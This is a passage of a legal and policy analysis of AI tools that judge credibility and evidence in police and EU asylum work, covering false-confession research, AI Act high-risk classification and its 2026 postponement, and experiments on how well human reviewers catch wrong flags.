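
In *The social psychology of false confessions* (1996), Kassin and Kiechel asked students to type letters on a computer and warned them not to press the ALT key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter falsely accused them of pressing it. Among those who typed slowly and faced no witness, 35% signed a confession. Among those who typed fast and heard another person claim to have seen them press the key, everyone signed, 65% came to believe they had done it, and 35% made up details about how it happened.

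A false recording can be more persuasive than a claim that one exists. In *Innocent but proven guilty* (2009), Nash and Wade falsely accused people of cheating in a gambling task. Those who saw a doctored video of themselves were more likely to confess without resistance, and to believe in their own guilt, than those who were only told that a video existed. If police software wrongly matched a suspect's face to a recording, showing him the match might have a similar effect.

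Telling a suspect that evidence will be checked later can also lead to a false confession, even if officers don't claim to have a result. In *Inside interrogation* (2011), Perillo and Kassin told some participants that their keystrokes had been recorded and would be examined later, and this bluff increased false confessions. Some innocent participants thought the record would clear them, so signing seemed less risky. An innocent suspect may likewise confess because he expects the software to clear him, and the software may then wrongly flag him.

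These experiments do not show how often real suspects confess falsely. Pressing a key is trivial and easy to do by accident, whereas a suspect usually knows whether he robbed someone and may face prison. But false evidence has also contributed to confessions in serious cases. In 1988 an American detective falsely told 17-year-old Martin Tankleff that his badly injured father had named him as the attacker. Tankleff began to think he might have blacked out, and confessed. He spent about 17 years in prison before a court overturned his convictions for murdering his parents.

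Even a low rate of false confessions could be a problem if most flags are wrong. When 2% of 1,000 statements are false, the hypothetical program from the beginning correctly flags 18 statements and wrongly flags 98. If half of the flagged liars and one in ten of the flagged truthful people confess when confronted, there would be 9 true confessions and about 10 false ones. Police who took every confession as proof that the flag was right would conclude that the program worked well. Some of the admissions in VeriPol's pilot could also be false, which would make VeriPol look more accurate than it was.

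Countries have different rules on lying to suspects. The US Supreme Court accepted a confession in *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969) even though police had falsely told the suspect that his companion had confessed. American courts consider all the circumstances of a confession, and some reject confessions obtained with fabricated documents, as a Florida appeals court did in *State v. Cayward* (1989) after police used fake laboratory reports. In 2021, Illinois became the first state to restrict police deception of minors.

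Section 136a of Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure forbids deception in questioning, and courts may not use a statement obtained by deception even if the suspect consents to its use. In Spain, Article 389 of the Criminal Procedure Act forbids trick questions and leading questions. England has no general ban on deception, but its courts can exclude a confession as unfair or unreliable. In *R v Mason* (1987), the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction because police had falsely told the suspect and his solicitor that they had found the suspect's fingerprint.

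Rules against deception offer little protection if the officer believes an incorrect output. German courts generally apply Section 136a only to deliberate deception, so an honest mistake about a score may not breach it. Section 76 of England's Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 offers more protection. Once the defence raises the issue, the prosecution must prove that the confession did not result from anything said or done that was likely to make it unreliable, even if the officer acted in good faith. All these countries could reduce the risk by requiring officers to ask for a free account before mentioning an output, and to present the output as uncertain.

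### A false flag in an asylum case

Suppose a Syrian from Deir ez-Zor asks for asylum at an EU border, and a speech program wrongly identifies his dialect as Iraqi. The table traces this error through the asylum procedure. Unless noted otherwise, the articles are from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024), which covers applications lodged since 12 June 2026.

| Step | Rule | Does a legal effect arise? |
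|---|---|---|
| The caseworker asks more about his home town | Article 12 lets him explain contradictions | No |
| The caseworker disbelieves his origin | Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1347 governs the assessment | Not by itself, but it can decide the claim |
| The authority accelerates the examination | Articles 35 and 42 | Probably: the time limit falls from six months to three |
| The authority uses the border procedure | Articles 43 to 45, 51 and 54 | Yes: he may not enter the country, normally for up to 12 weeks |
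| The authority refuses protection | Articles 36 and 39 | Yes: he receives no protection status |
| The authority issues a return decision | Article 37 | Yes: he has to leave |
| The authorities remove him | Article 68 limits his right to stay during an appeal | Yes |

The accelerated procedure is the first step at which a wrong result can clearly reduce an applicant's chances of correcting it. Article 42 requires acceleration if the applicant's statements are clearly contradictory or false and this makes the claim clearly unconvincing. It also requires acceleration if the authority, after giving the applicant a full opportunity to show good cause, considers that he intentionally misled it with false information or documents. This second finding normally leads to the border procedure if he has not yet received permission to enter.

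A speech report alone should not be enough for either ground to apply. A dialect that resembles Iraqi Arabic does not make a claim to come from eastern Syria clearly false, and a percentage cannot show that somebody intended to mislead. Even when a document check correctly detects a forgery, it does not show that the applicant knew about it, so a caseworker who treats a flag as proof of intent skips the most important part of the legal test.

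The mistake becomes harder to correct after a refusal. If a ground for acceleration applies, national law must set an appeal deadline of five to ten days, instead of two weeks to a month. In that time the applicant may have to find a lawyer and a linguist who can explain the dialect of Deir ez-Zor. In many accelerated and border cases he also has no automatic right to stay until the appeal ends, and has to ask a court for permission.

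A British case shows that automated evidence can lead to removal from the country. Palmiotto recounts that the Home Office relied on voice recognition software to accuse tens of thousands of foreign students of cheating in an English language test. It cancelled visas and refused pending applications, and some students were detained or had to leave. Audits and expert opinions later found serious errors in the system. Under Palmiotto's taxonomy, the software had only supplied evidence, so the special protection against solely automated decisions would not have applied.

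## How the EU AI Act classifies these tools

The EU's AI Act can apply to software that only supplies evidence, which the rules on automated decisions mostly don't cover. The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk based on its intended purpose. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, must test and document a high-risk system before anyone uses it. The authority that uses the system also has duties. The Act bans some AI systems, but high-risk systems remain legal.

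Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk purposes. The most detailed explanation of that list is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft closed in July and that the Commission had not adopted a final version as of 20 November. The examples below may therefore still change, and even the final guidelines will not bind courts.

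### An officer's involvement does not change the class

A camera that rates a suspect's answers as truthful or deceptive is still a lie detector, and still high-risk, even if the company selling it to the police instructs officers to confirm every rating. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. The Act requires human oversight once a system is high-risk. There is also a practical reason for this classification, which is that officers may rely too heavily on an output, so it can influence a decision that a person formally makes.

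The officer's role matters only as evidence of how small the software's task is. Legal 500 points out that under the draft, a restriction in the terms of use is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the product's marketing promotes high-risk uses.

An organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider, as Data Protection Report notes. If an asylum office tells caseworkers to paste transcripts into an ordinary chatbot and ask whether the account is believable, the office may take on a provider's duties, which it could find hard to fulfil. Article 25, as amended in 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), normally requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation and describe known failures, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk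 one.

Annex III of the AI Act covers police and asylum tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" under EU or national law, so a tool can comply with the Act and still be unlawful. A lie detector, for example, could breach a country's rules on criminal procedure.

### The four relevant entries in Annex III

Most of the tools that check statements and documents come under one of four entries:

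- **Point 6(b):** lie detectors and similar tools for the police;
- **Point 6(c):** tools for the police that evaluate the reliability of evidence during a criminal investigation or prosecution;
- **Point 7(a):** lie detectors and similar tools for migration, asylum and border control;
- **Point 7(c):** tools that help an authority examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints, including the reliability of evidence.

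"Similar tools" in points 6(b) and 7(a) include voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain imaging and software that interprets body language or tiny facial movements. These tools all infer deception. A program that analyses a voice to identify a dialect does not infer deception, so it falls under point 7(c).

According to the European Commission, point 6(c) includes checks on whether someone has altered a file, whether a source is reliable, and whether evidence is consistent with itself and with other information. Deepfake detectors for witnesses' videos and programs that look for forged signatures both fall under this entry.

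Point 7(c) is broader still, because it covers help with the whole examination, including early steps such as analysing the interview or selecting country information, if the result can influence the substance of the decision. The Commission mentions software that highlights inconsistencies, prioritises issues or recommends next steps.

The Act can classify the same document check differently depending on which office uses it. Point 7(d), on identifying people at borders, excludes the verification of travel documents. But if an asylum office uses AI to look for copied signatures or unusual inks when examining a claim, the Commission considers the tool high-risk under point 7(c). Checking a passport chip's digital signature follows fixed rules, so a tool that does only this is probably not an AI system. The Commission lists chip checks as high-risk only where an AI system performs them.

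### Four ways out, and two limits

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though Annex III covers its purpose. This filter applies if the system's task meets any one of four conditions:

| Condition | Example in an asylum office |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting documents into fixed folders without ranking or omitting any |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Correcting the grammar of a finished decision |
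| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed assessment unless a human properly reviews it | Finding an office whose refusal rate differs from the others |
| A task that prepares for an assessment | Transcribing or translating an interview |

The provider decides for itself whether a condition applies. It must write down its reasons before the system goes into use and register the system in an EU database. National supervisors can check the assessment, order corrections and impose penalties if a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission wants all four conditions to be read narrowly because they create an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

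An Annex III tool that scores a person's credibility is always high-risk, because the exemption from that category doesn't cover profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Tools that analyse phone data are harder to classify. The Commission would exempt a program that extracts all the location data from a phone and lists them without giving any item more weight. Software that uses the same data to conclude that an applicant probably never lived in Eritrea is high-risk because it evaluates the applicant. The German asylum office's phone reports are meant to help establish an applicant's origin, so they are closer to the high-risk example.

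Components that work together also count as one system. Suppose a company sells an asylum office an assistant that transcribes two interviews, translates them, compares the accounts and lists the main contradictions. Transcription and translation could be exempt on their own, but the whole assistant is high-risk because its list can influence the decision. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another, and it can apply when one part isn't AI. The Commission gives a border control example in which statistics from an AI system are combined with a simple set of rules that flags individual travellers, and it treats the combination as high-risk.

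This rule prevents a vendor from splitting a credibility checker into harmless-looking modules. It still allows for tools that are truly separate, but an authority that buys a transcription program and later connects it to a contradiction finder can no longer treat the two as separate.

### Where common tools would fall

In the table, "exempt" means the tool falls under Annex III but qualifies for the filter, so the provider must still document and register it. "Outside" means none of the four entries covers the tool, so this registration isn't required. The table follows the draft's classification where the draft has a matching example, and "probably" marks a classification inferred from the draft's criteria.

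| Tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that scores a suspect's truthfulness | High-risk, 6(b) | It infers deception |
| The same camera in an asylum interview | High-risk, 7(a) | It infers deception |
| Police deepfake detector | High-risk, 6(c) | It tests the authenticity of evidence |
| Robbery report classifier like VeriPol | Probably high-risk, 6(c) | It estimates whether a complainant's statement is reliable |
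| Speech analysis that indicates an applicant's origin | High-risk, 7(c) | Caseworkers use the result as evidence |
| Phone analysis that tests an applicant's route | High-risk, 7(c) | It supports or challenges the account |
| Transcription of an asylum interview | Exempt, 7(c) | It prepares the record |
| Transcription of a police interview | Outside | It does not evaluate evidence |
| Search tool for general country information | Probably exempt, 7(c) | It does not analyse the individual case |
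| Search tool that selects country information to challenge a particular account | Probably high-risk, 7(c) | It uses the content of a live case to test the evidence |
| Police search by meaning, or a timeline of events | Outside | It organises evidence without judging its reliability |

Point 6(c) applies only during a criminal investigation or prosecution, so a vendor might argue that it does not cover VeriPol because a complaint comes before the investigation. In most cases this argument should fail, since the police use the complaint to decide what to investigate. Scoring whether a complainant is lying is also profiling, which point 6(e) of Annex III covers separately when the police use it to detect or investigate crime.

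### When a difference becomes a credibility concern

The distinction between marking verbatim differences and labelling them as credibility concerns is less simple than it sounds. Take the Ethiopian woman whose brother's arrest appears under 2013 in one interview record and under 2020 in the other. A comparison program could handle her two records in several ways:

1. It marks every word that differs, including "took" and "arrested".
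2. It ignores the rewording and shows only the different years and hours.
3. It labels the different years as a credibility concern.
4. It suggests that the caseworker ask her why she changed the date.

The program in step 1 is exempt. Those in steps 3 and 4 are high-risk, because the European Commission exempts a tool only if it gives no credibility assessment and recommends no questions. The program in step 2 is also high-risk, although it gives no label or recommendation and a vendor might therefore present it as neutral. To hide the rewording, it has to determine which differences matter, and the Commission does not exempt any tool that evaluates their significance. The Commission also separately classes as high-risk a tool that identifies "substantive" discrepancies with earlier submissions.

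A vendor can't avoid this by renaming "credibility concern" as "point to clarify". Sorting the differences by importance or showing only the top ten would have the same effect, because the caseworker would still see the software's choice.

The exemption covers very little. Programs that compare two texts word for word follow fixed rules, so many are probably not AI systems and need no exemption. They are also of little use for comparing interviews. A program that could recognise the Ethiopian calendar and offer it as an explanation for differing dates would be high-risk.

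That is still the right result, because a program that explains differences may explain them wrongly, so somebody should test it first. But if a cheap, exempt program highlights nearly everything, caseworkers may be tempted to ask a general chatbot which differences matter. An authority that allows this would be using AI for a high-risk purpose without the required tests.

### Summaries can be exempt whatever their error rate

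The European Commission would exempt software that produces neutral summaries of asylum interviews from the high-risk category, as long as the software does not give advice or suggest an outcome. The accuracy of the summaries does not affect the exemption. If a system meets one of the four conditions for exemption, there is no separate assessment of how much risk remains.

The Home Office's summarising tool had a 22% failure rate on first review. The AI Act does not apply to the Home Office, but if an EU asylum office used the same kind of tool with the same failure rate, its provider could claim the exemption and avoid the Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems.

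Under the draft, a summarising tool loses the exemption if it goes beyond its function, for example by introducing elements that are not in the applicant's statements, such as an invented arrest. But classification depends on what the provider intends, and providers don't intend their software to invent facts. A supervisor could reply that a provider who knows its summaries often contain inventions can't honestly call them neutral. That argument would not help an applicant whose summary leaves out her uncle's arrest, because nothing has been added.

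The draft is also inconsistent about omissions. It exempts file-sorting software only if the software neither ranks documents by importance nor omits any, and even labelling material "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task. Yet it treats summarising the applicant's transcript as preparation, although every summary leaves out most of the transcript. It is hard to see why choosing between the applicant's sentences could not influence a decision, as choosing between documents can.

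The Commission has reasonable grounds for classifying these tools by purpose. A provider can identify a tool's purpose before anyone uses it, whereas error rates vary with the language and the interview and change with each new model. Treating every summary tool as high-risk could also delay tools that help caseworkers find information in long files. But the Commission could keep the purpose test and still ask for evidence of neutrality, for example by requiring providers who claim this exemption to measure how often the summaries add, change or omit important facts.

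### Police searches and suspects' statements

Point 6(c) covers only tools that evaluate reliability. The European Commission therefore places many other police tools outside it, including those for translation, document clustering, timeline reconstruction and semantic search, which finds passages by meaning. But in an asylum case, software that uses the applicant's statements to prioritise evidence is high-risk.

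Search software can hurt a suspect even when it doesn't judge the reliability of evidence. Suppose a man says he spent the evening at his sister's flat, and the police search 10,000 messages for anything relevant. The software shows the 20 closest matches. The best evidence for his alibi is a message from his sister asking whether he got home safely, but it ranks 35th, so the officer never reads it.

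Timelines can involve judgements too. If one witness puts a car outside a shop at nine and another at ten, a program that shows both times organises the evidence, while one that keeps only the more likely time chooses which account to accept. Whatever the vendor calls it, the second program should fall under point 6(c), based on the Commission's definition of reliability.

The gap comes mainly from the Act itself. Point 7(c) covers assistance with the whole examination of an application, but point 6(c) does not cover assistance with a whole criminal investigation. The prosecution's duty to prove guilt gives a suspect less protection if neither the police nor the defence finds a message like the sister's. Guidelines cannot add a new purpose to Annex III, but the Commission can propose one through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, if the Act's conditions are met.

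It is also unclear whether point 6(c) covers suspects' own statements. In the Commission's example, software assesses the credibility of "informants or witnesses" by checking whether their statements are consistent and fit verified facts, and whether the same source was accurate in the past. The example does not mention suspects. A vendor could argue that a suspect is not a source in this sense, so a program that scores only the text of a suspect's interview falls outside point 6(c). The program would also fall outside point 6(b) if it did not measure the suspect's body or behaviour.

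This reading is unconvincing. The words "such as" show that informants and witnesses are only examples, and the Act refers to evidence without limiting whose evidence it is. A suspect's recorded answers can become evidence at trial. It would also make little sense to require strict testing of software that checks a bystander's account but not of software that checks the account of a suspect who may go to prison. Even if a court accepted the vendor's argument, scoring a suspect's reliability from personal data would probably be profiling under point 6(e). The final guidelines could resolve the question by adding the word "suspects".

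### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties for these tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them by 16 months. The reason given in its preamble is delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervisors. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

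| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including emotion recognition at work and in education, and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including notices about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the purposes in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
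| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of large EU databases, such as the asylum fingerprint database Eurodac, if in use before 2 August 2027 |

The amendment did not postpone the AI literacy duty, but it did weaken it. The amended text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires authorities to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) confirms that the transparency duties have applied on schedule. Data protection law continues to apply.

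The high-risk duties apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design is significantly changed after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, according to Legal 500. Article 111(1), reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets a separate deadline for the large databases.

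Germany's speech analysis program DIAS could benefit from this grace period. The Commission's example of software that indicates "a likely country or region of origin" from recorded speech describes DIAS almost exactly. The German government denies that DIAS uses machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI system is open to dispute. If it does, it may not have to meet the high-risk requirements until 2030, 13 years after its introduction. A significant redesign after December 2027 would end the grace period early. Adding a few recordings to an existing model probably would not count as a significant redesign, but replacing the method that calculates the percentages might.

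The transition rules also give authorities an incentive to start using tools early. A tool first used on 1 December 2027 can have another two years and eight months to comply, while one first used a day later must comply immediately. Tools based on language models may get less extra time because their developers often replace the underlying model.

### What providers and authorities must do

Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider must manage risks throughout development, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation and make the system log its operation automatically. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. For a speech analysis program, this would give caseworkers an official figure to start from, although the Act sets no maximum error rate.

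Before releasing a system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements. Data Protection Report notes that the provider must also attach the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. Most providers of the tools in points 6 and 7 assess their own systems. The European Commission expects an outside assessment if the tool also falls under the Act's biometric entries, as a lie detector that recognises emotions from a face would. A text classifier like VeriPol would normally need no outside assessment, even though its mistakes could do just as much harm.

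The authority must follow the system's instructions for use, monitor its performance and assign competent people to oversee it. It also has two further duties that are especially important for people who later dispute a result.

**Impact assessment.** Before first use, a public authority must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm their fundamental rights and what the authority will do if that happens. For example, an asylum office with a speech analysis program would have to consider the risk to people from border regions. Under the amended Article 27, the office can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, but a study of data security may contain little about wrongful refusals.

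The authority must keep the system's automatically generated logs for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months would often be too short in asylum cases, since the first decision alone can take that long. If the authority deletes the logs before an appeal, it may be impossible to tell which recording or software version produced the result.

The public cannot read the registration entries for police, asylum and border systems, because Article 49 puts them in a restricted part of the EU database that is open only to the Commission and certain national authorities. This includes entries for tools that a provider has exempted through the filter. The entries also omit the summary of the impact assessment that other public authorities must provide. Some secrecy is justified, because details of a forgery detector could help forgers. Hiding an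 asylum office's use of software to summarise interviews is harder to justify.

Supervision therefore depends on the authorities with access. Member states must give this task to their data protection authority or to a body with similar independence. They can decide to what extent their public bodies can be fined.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion ends if someone also uses the system for police or asylum work. If a company offers the same voice analysis program to the police and an intelligence service, the European Commission considers the program high-risk, but only the police have the duties of a user. It is less clear whether the Act applies if an intelligence service runs the analysis for its own purposes and then tells the asylum office only that the applicant is probably not Syrian.

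## What human review requires and whether it works

Human review means that an officer examines an output and has the evidence, competence, time and authority to reject it. An officer who is told only that an applicant is "probably not Syrian" cannot review that result. The AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, but the experiments so far give little reason to assume that people will catch a program's mistakes unless they have other information to check its output against.

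### What the law requires

The AI Act divides the work between the company that provides a high-risk system and the authority that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the provider's part as amended in July 2026. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
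- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the authority's duties. The authority must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed endangers people's rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority. The Act does not define "support", but it would be hard to argue that an officer without enough time to look at the evidence has the necessary support.

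These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Data protection law already applies, and under it a decision counts as solely automated unless an officer is meaningfully involved. European guidelines require more than a "token gesture". The officer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. Palmiotto adds that national regulators and courts look at the whole organisation, including its reporting lines, chains of approval, staff training and internal policies.

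The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, turns these criteria into practical questions, such as whether reviewers can consider circumstances that the algorithm leaves out, get more information, correct wrong data and go against the result. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. The draft also covers workload, the timing of the review and the order in which reviewers see the data. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

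The Dutch draft also warns that a number can be harder to reject than it should be. An interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership may start to doubt that impression if an algorithm gives the applicant a 9, because they can't express it as precisely as a score. A caseworker who finds an applicant's account of life in Deir ez-Zor convincing has the same problem when the speech report gives 80% for Iraqi.

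In Britain, the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. But the ICO looked at how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment and found that many relied on them without effective human oversight, as A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports. Police forces and asylum offices may do better or worse.

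### An officer who signs every flag

Suppose an asylum office uses a program that compares interview records, and half of its flags are wrong. A caseworker receives 30 flags in a month. Her screen shows a score and two short quotations for each. She can accept a flag with one click, but she has to write an explanation and get her team leader's approval to reject one. She spends about a minute on each flag and accepts all 30.

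The caseworker has formally reviewed every flag, but nobody has told her that half of them are wrong, so she doesn't understand the system's limits. She misreads a score of 80 as an 80% chance that the applicant is lying. She has not opened the interview recordings, so she has not considered all the relevant data. She is allowed to reject a flag, but her office has made rejecting one much more work than accepting it.

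The chance that all 30 flags happened to be right is about one in a billion.

Most of the fault lies with the office. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for making providers responsible for awareness of the bias while doing too little about its causes in systems' design and context of use. Even if a provider showed a warning about over-reliance on every screen, this caseworker would probably click past it. The provider doesn't control her caseload or her office's rule about rejections.

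### Overruling a lie detector

Several experiments have tested what happens when people can overrule a program that tries to detect lies in text. In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 short descriptions of plans for the coming week. Some writers described their own plans, and the others pretended a stranger's plan was theirs. They trained a program on most of the descriptions and tested it on the rest, and 586 volunteers judged 325 of the test descriptions.

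Some volunteers worked without the program. Others saw its rating on a scale from 0 to 100, which some of them could change freely and the rest could change by up to 10 points.

| Who judged | Accuracy | Liars caught | Truth-tellers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 69% | 76% | 40% |
| Volunteers alone | 50% | 24% | 22% |
| Volunteers who could overrule the program | 51% | 25% | 24% |
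| Volunteers who could move its rating by 10 points | 67% | 60% | 26% |

When volunteers could overrule the program freely, the share of truth-tellers wrongly flagged fell from 40% to 24%. But truth-tellers were then flagged about as often as liars, so a flag no longer helped to distinguish between them. The volunteers tended to move ratings towards "truthful" whether or not the writer was lying. Limiting their changes to 10 points worked much better, because it preserved most of the program's assessment while still reducing false flags.

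The volunteers had only the text and didn't know how accurate the program was. Unlike officers, they could not ask questions or check records. The result is a good reason not to let officers review a flag by rereading the statement and deciding whether it feels true.

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) studied how a lie-detection program changes people's willingness to accuse. Each of 2,040 volunteers judged one statement, knowing that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. The program was right 67% of the time but flagged 47% of the true statements as lies.

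| Volunteers | Accused the writer | Accused after a "lie" result |
|---|---|---|
| Had no program | 19% | – |
| Saw the result automatically | 30% | 40% |
| Paid 5p to see the result | 58% | 85% |

About a third of the volunteers who could buy the result did so. To test whether buyers were simply more suspicious people, the researchers let another group choose whether to buy the result, then refunded the buyers and withheld it. In that group, buyers accused 28% of the writers and non-buyers 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. Receiving a result they had asked for therefore seems to have made the first group's buyers more willing to accuse.

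This complicates the advice to run checks only where there is already a specific doubt. Limiting checks to those cases makes a larger share of the flags correct, but an officer who has chosen to run a check may be less inclined to question its result.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues told 373 volunteers that a simulated AI was either 54% or 89% accurate, and showed them how confident it was about each statement. The two earlier studies had left out this information. On a 100-point scale, the volunteers moved the AI's "lie" ratings about 19 points towards truthful on average, but its "truthful" ratings only 5 points towards deceptive. With the more accurate AI, their AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the AI alone. With the less accurate one, they did about as badly as the AI alone.

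The volunteers also departed further from "lie" ratings when the AI was more confident. The scale may partly explain this, since a person who ignores the AI and answers near the middle will be further from an extreme rating than from a moderate one. But the scale can't explain why they resisted "lie" ratings more than "truth" ratings. One likely reason is that people generally assume others are honest and dislike calling them liars. Officers whose job includes finding false claims may be less reluctant to do so.

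The program did better than its human reviewers in all three studies, but that doesn't mean it should decide alone. If 2% of 1,000 statements are false, Kleinberg and Verschuere's program would flag 392 true statements and about 15 false ones.

### When people accept too much

In studies of other tasks, people trusted AI too readily. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people in a Wharton business school study accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time and felt more confident than people working without AI. But people can also reject good advice. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that users did so when the AI expressed low confidence or when its confidence did not match how often it was right.

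These findings are compatible with the lie-detection experiments. Accepting a "lie" result means accusing someone, unlike accepting an AI's answer to a factual question. If that difference matters, officers are most likely to over-rely on outputs that don't look like accusations, such as a transcript, a translation, a summary or a percentage for a dialect. An officer may hesitate over a "deceptive" label but not think to check whether the transcript omits a "not".

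There is less evidence about public officials. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person it concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful. An asylum office should therefore compare how often its officers reject flags for different nationalities, because an overall average could hide that they question flags on some groups and accept them on others.

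Nistor (2026), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in EU Asylum Procedures*, argues that authorities may treat a fingerprint match as an established fact, although the match depends on a similarity threshold. This legal analysis does not measure how officers behave. None of the experiments described here tested the most important situation, in which police officers or asylum caseworkers review flags with the full case file.

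### Does a duty of oversight make bad tools acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore cause harm by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty tools and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person overseeing them.

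The Home Office used a visa streaming tool from 2015 to 2020. According to Palmiotto, it sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and the level affected how closely officers examined an application. When campaigners challenged it in court, the Home Office answered that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". In that answer, the Home Office did not address whether the ratings were fair or whether officers ever corrected them. It agreed to stop using the tool before the court heard the case.

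Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

One reply to Green's objection is that the AI Act doesn't rely on human oversight alone. It also requires risk management, data checks and a stated level of accuracy, and Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against the risks that remain after these measures. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system stays high-risk when a human reviewer is added. The objection is therefore weaker against the Act than against data protection law, where meaningful human involvement lifts the restrictions on automated decisions. It is strongest for tools that are not subject to the high-risk duties,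 such as summarising software, because their main assurance is often that an officer makes the decision.

Green does not propose removing the officer, but he asks for evidence before an agency relies on one. Defenders of oversight can also say, correctly, that every wrong flag would stand without it, but that does not supply the evidence he asks for. A better reply is that the experiments used volunteers with no case file, so they may underestimate trained officers. An authority could test this at modest cost by giving officers past cases in which the truth later became clear and counting how many wrong flags they reject. Article 14 should expressly require such a test of the officer and the system together, but currently does not.

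Democratic approval is the less convincing part of his plan. The German parliament is publicly debating its bill on AI in migration, yet the bill still does not require AI systems to be tested before use.

### A procedure for reviewing a flag

The evidence suggests that review works best when the officer has something to compare the output with. The procedure below is meant to ensure this, though only some of it is required by law.

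| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Form a view before seeing the flag | Tested in simulated cases, not required |
| Open the original recording or document | Partly law: the officer must consider all relevant data |
| Look for innocent explanations | A similar method tested on another task, not required |
| Put the point to the person | Law for contradictions in EU asylum interviews; otherwise depends on the procedure |
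| Record reasons for accepting or rejecting the flag | Law for an asylum refusal as a whole, a proposal for each flag |
| Give the gravest cases to a second officer | A proposal for these tools |
| Review some unflagged cases too | A proposal |

An officer should read the account and write down which facts seem doubtful before seeing the AI's flag. In two experiments, volunteers judged mock defendants with advice from a supposed AI system, and wrong advice harmed their judgements more when they received it before forming their own. A general impression of whether the person is lying is of little use, because people who judge this from text alone do no better than chance. The drawback of writing down a view first is that some officers will then defend it against a correct flag.

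This order isn't always possible, because some results are meant to help the interviewer prepare. Even then, the office could hold back a speech report until the applicant has freely described where they grew up.

An officer reviewing a flag should check the original material. If the flag concerns two interviews, the officer should listen to both passages with an interpreter, because rereading the transcript would only repeat any error in it. If it concerns a document, the officer needs the document itself or a good scan, plus the specimen that the program compared it with. The software can make these checks much quicker by linking each flag to the exact minute or page.

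The officer should write down at least one innocent explanation for the flag, a way the statement could be true and still have been flagged. For example, the applicant may have used another calendar, bought a used phone or grown up near a border. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to evaluate research about it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little, but they were less biased when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. This is an old experiment on a different task, but it suggests that a specific exercise will help officers more than a general warning about automation bias.

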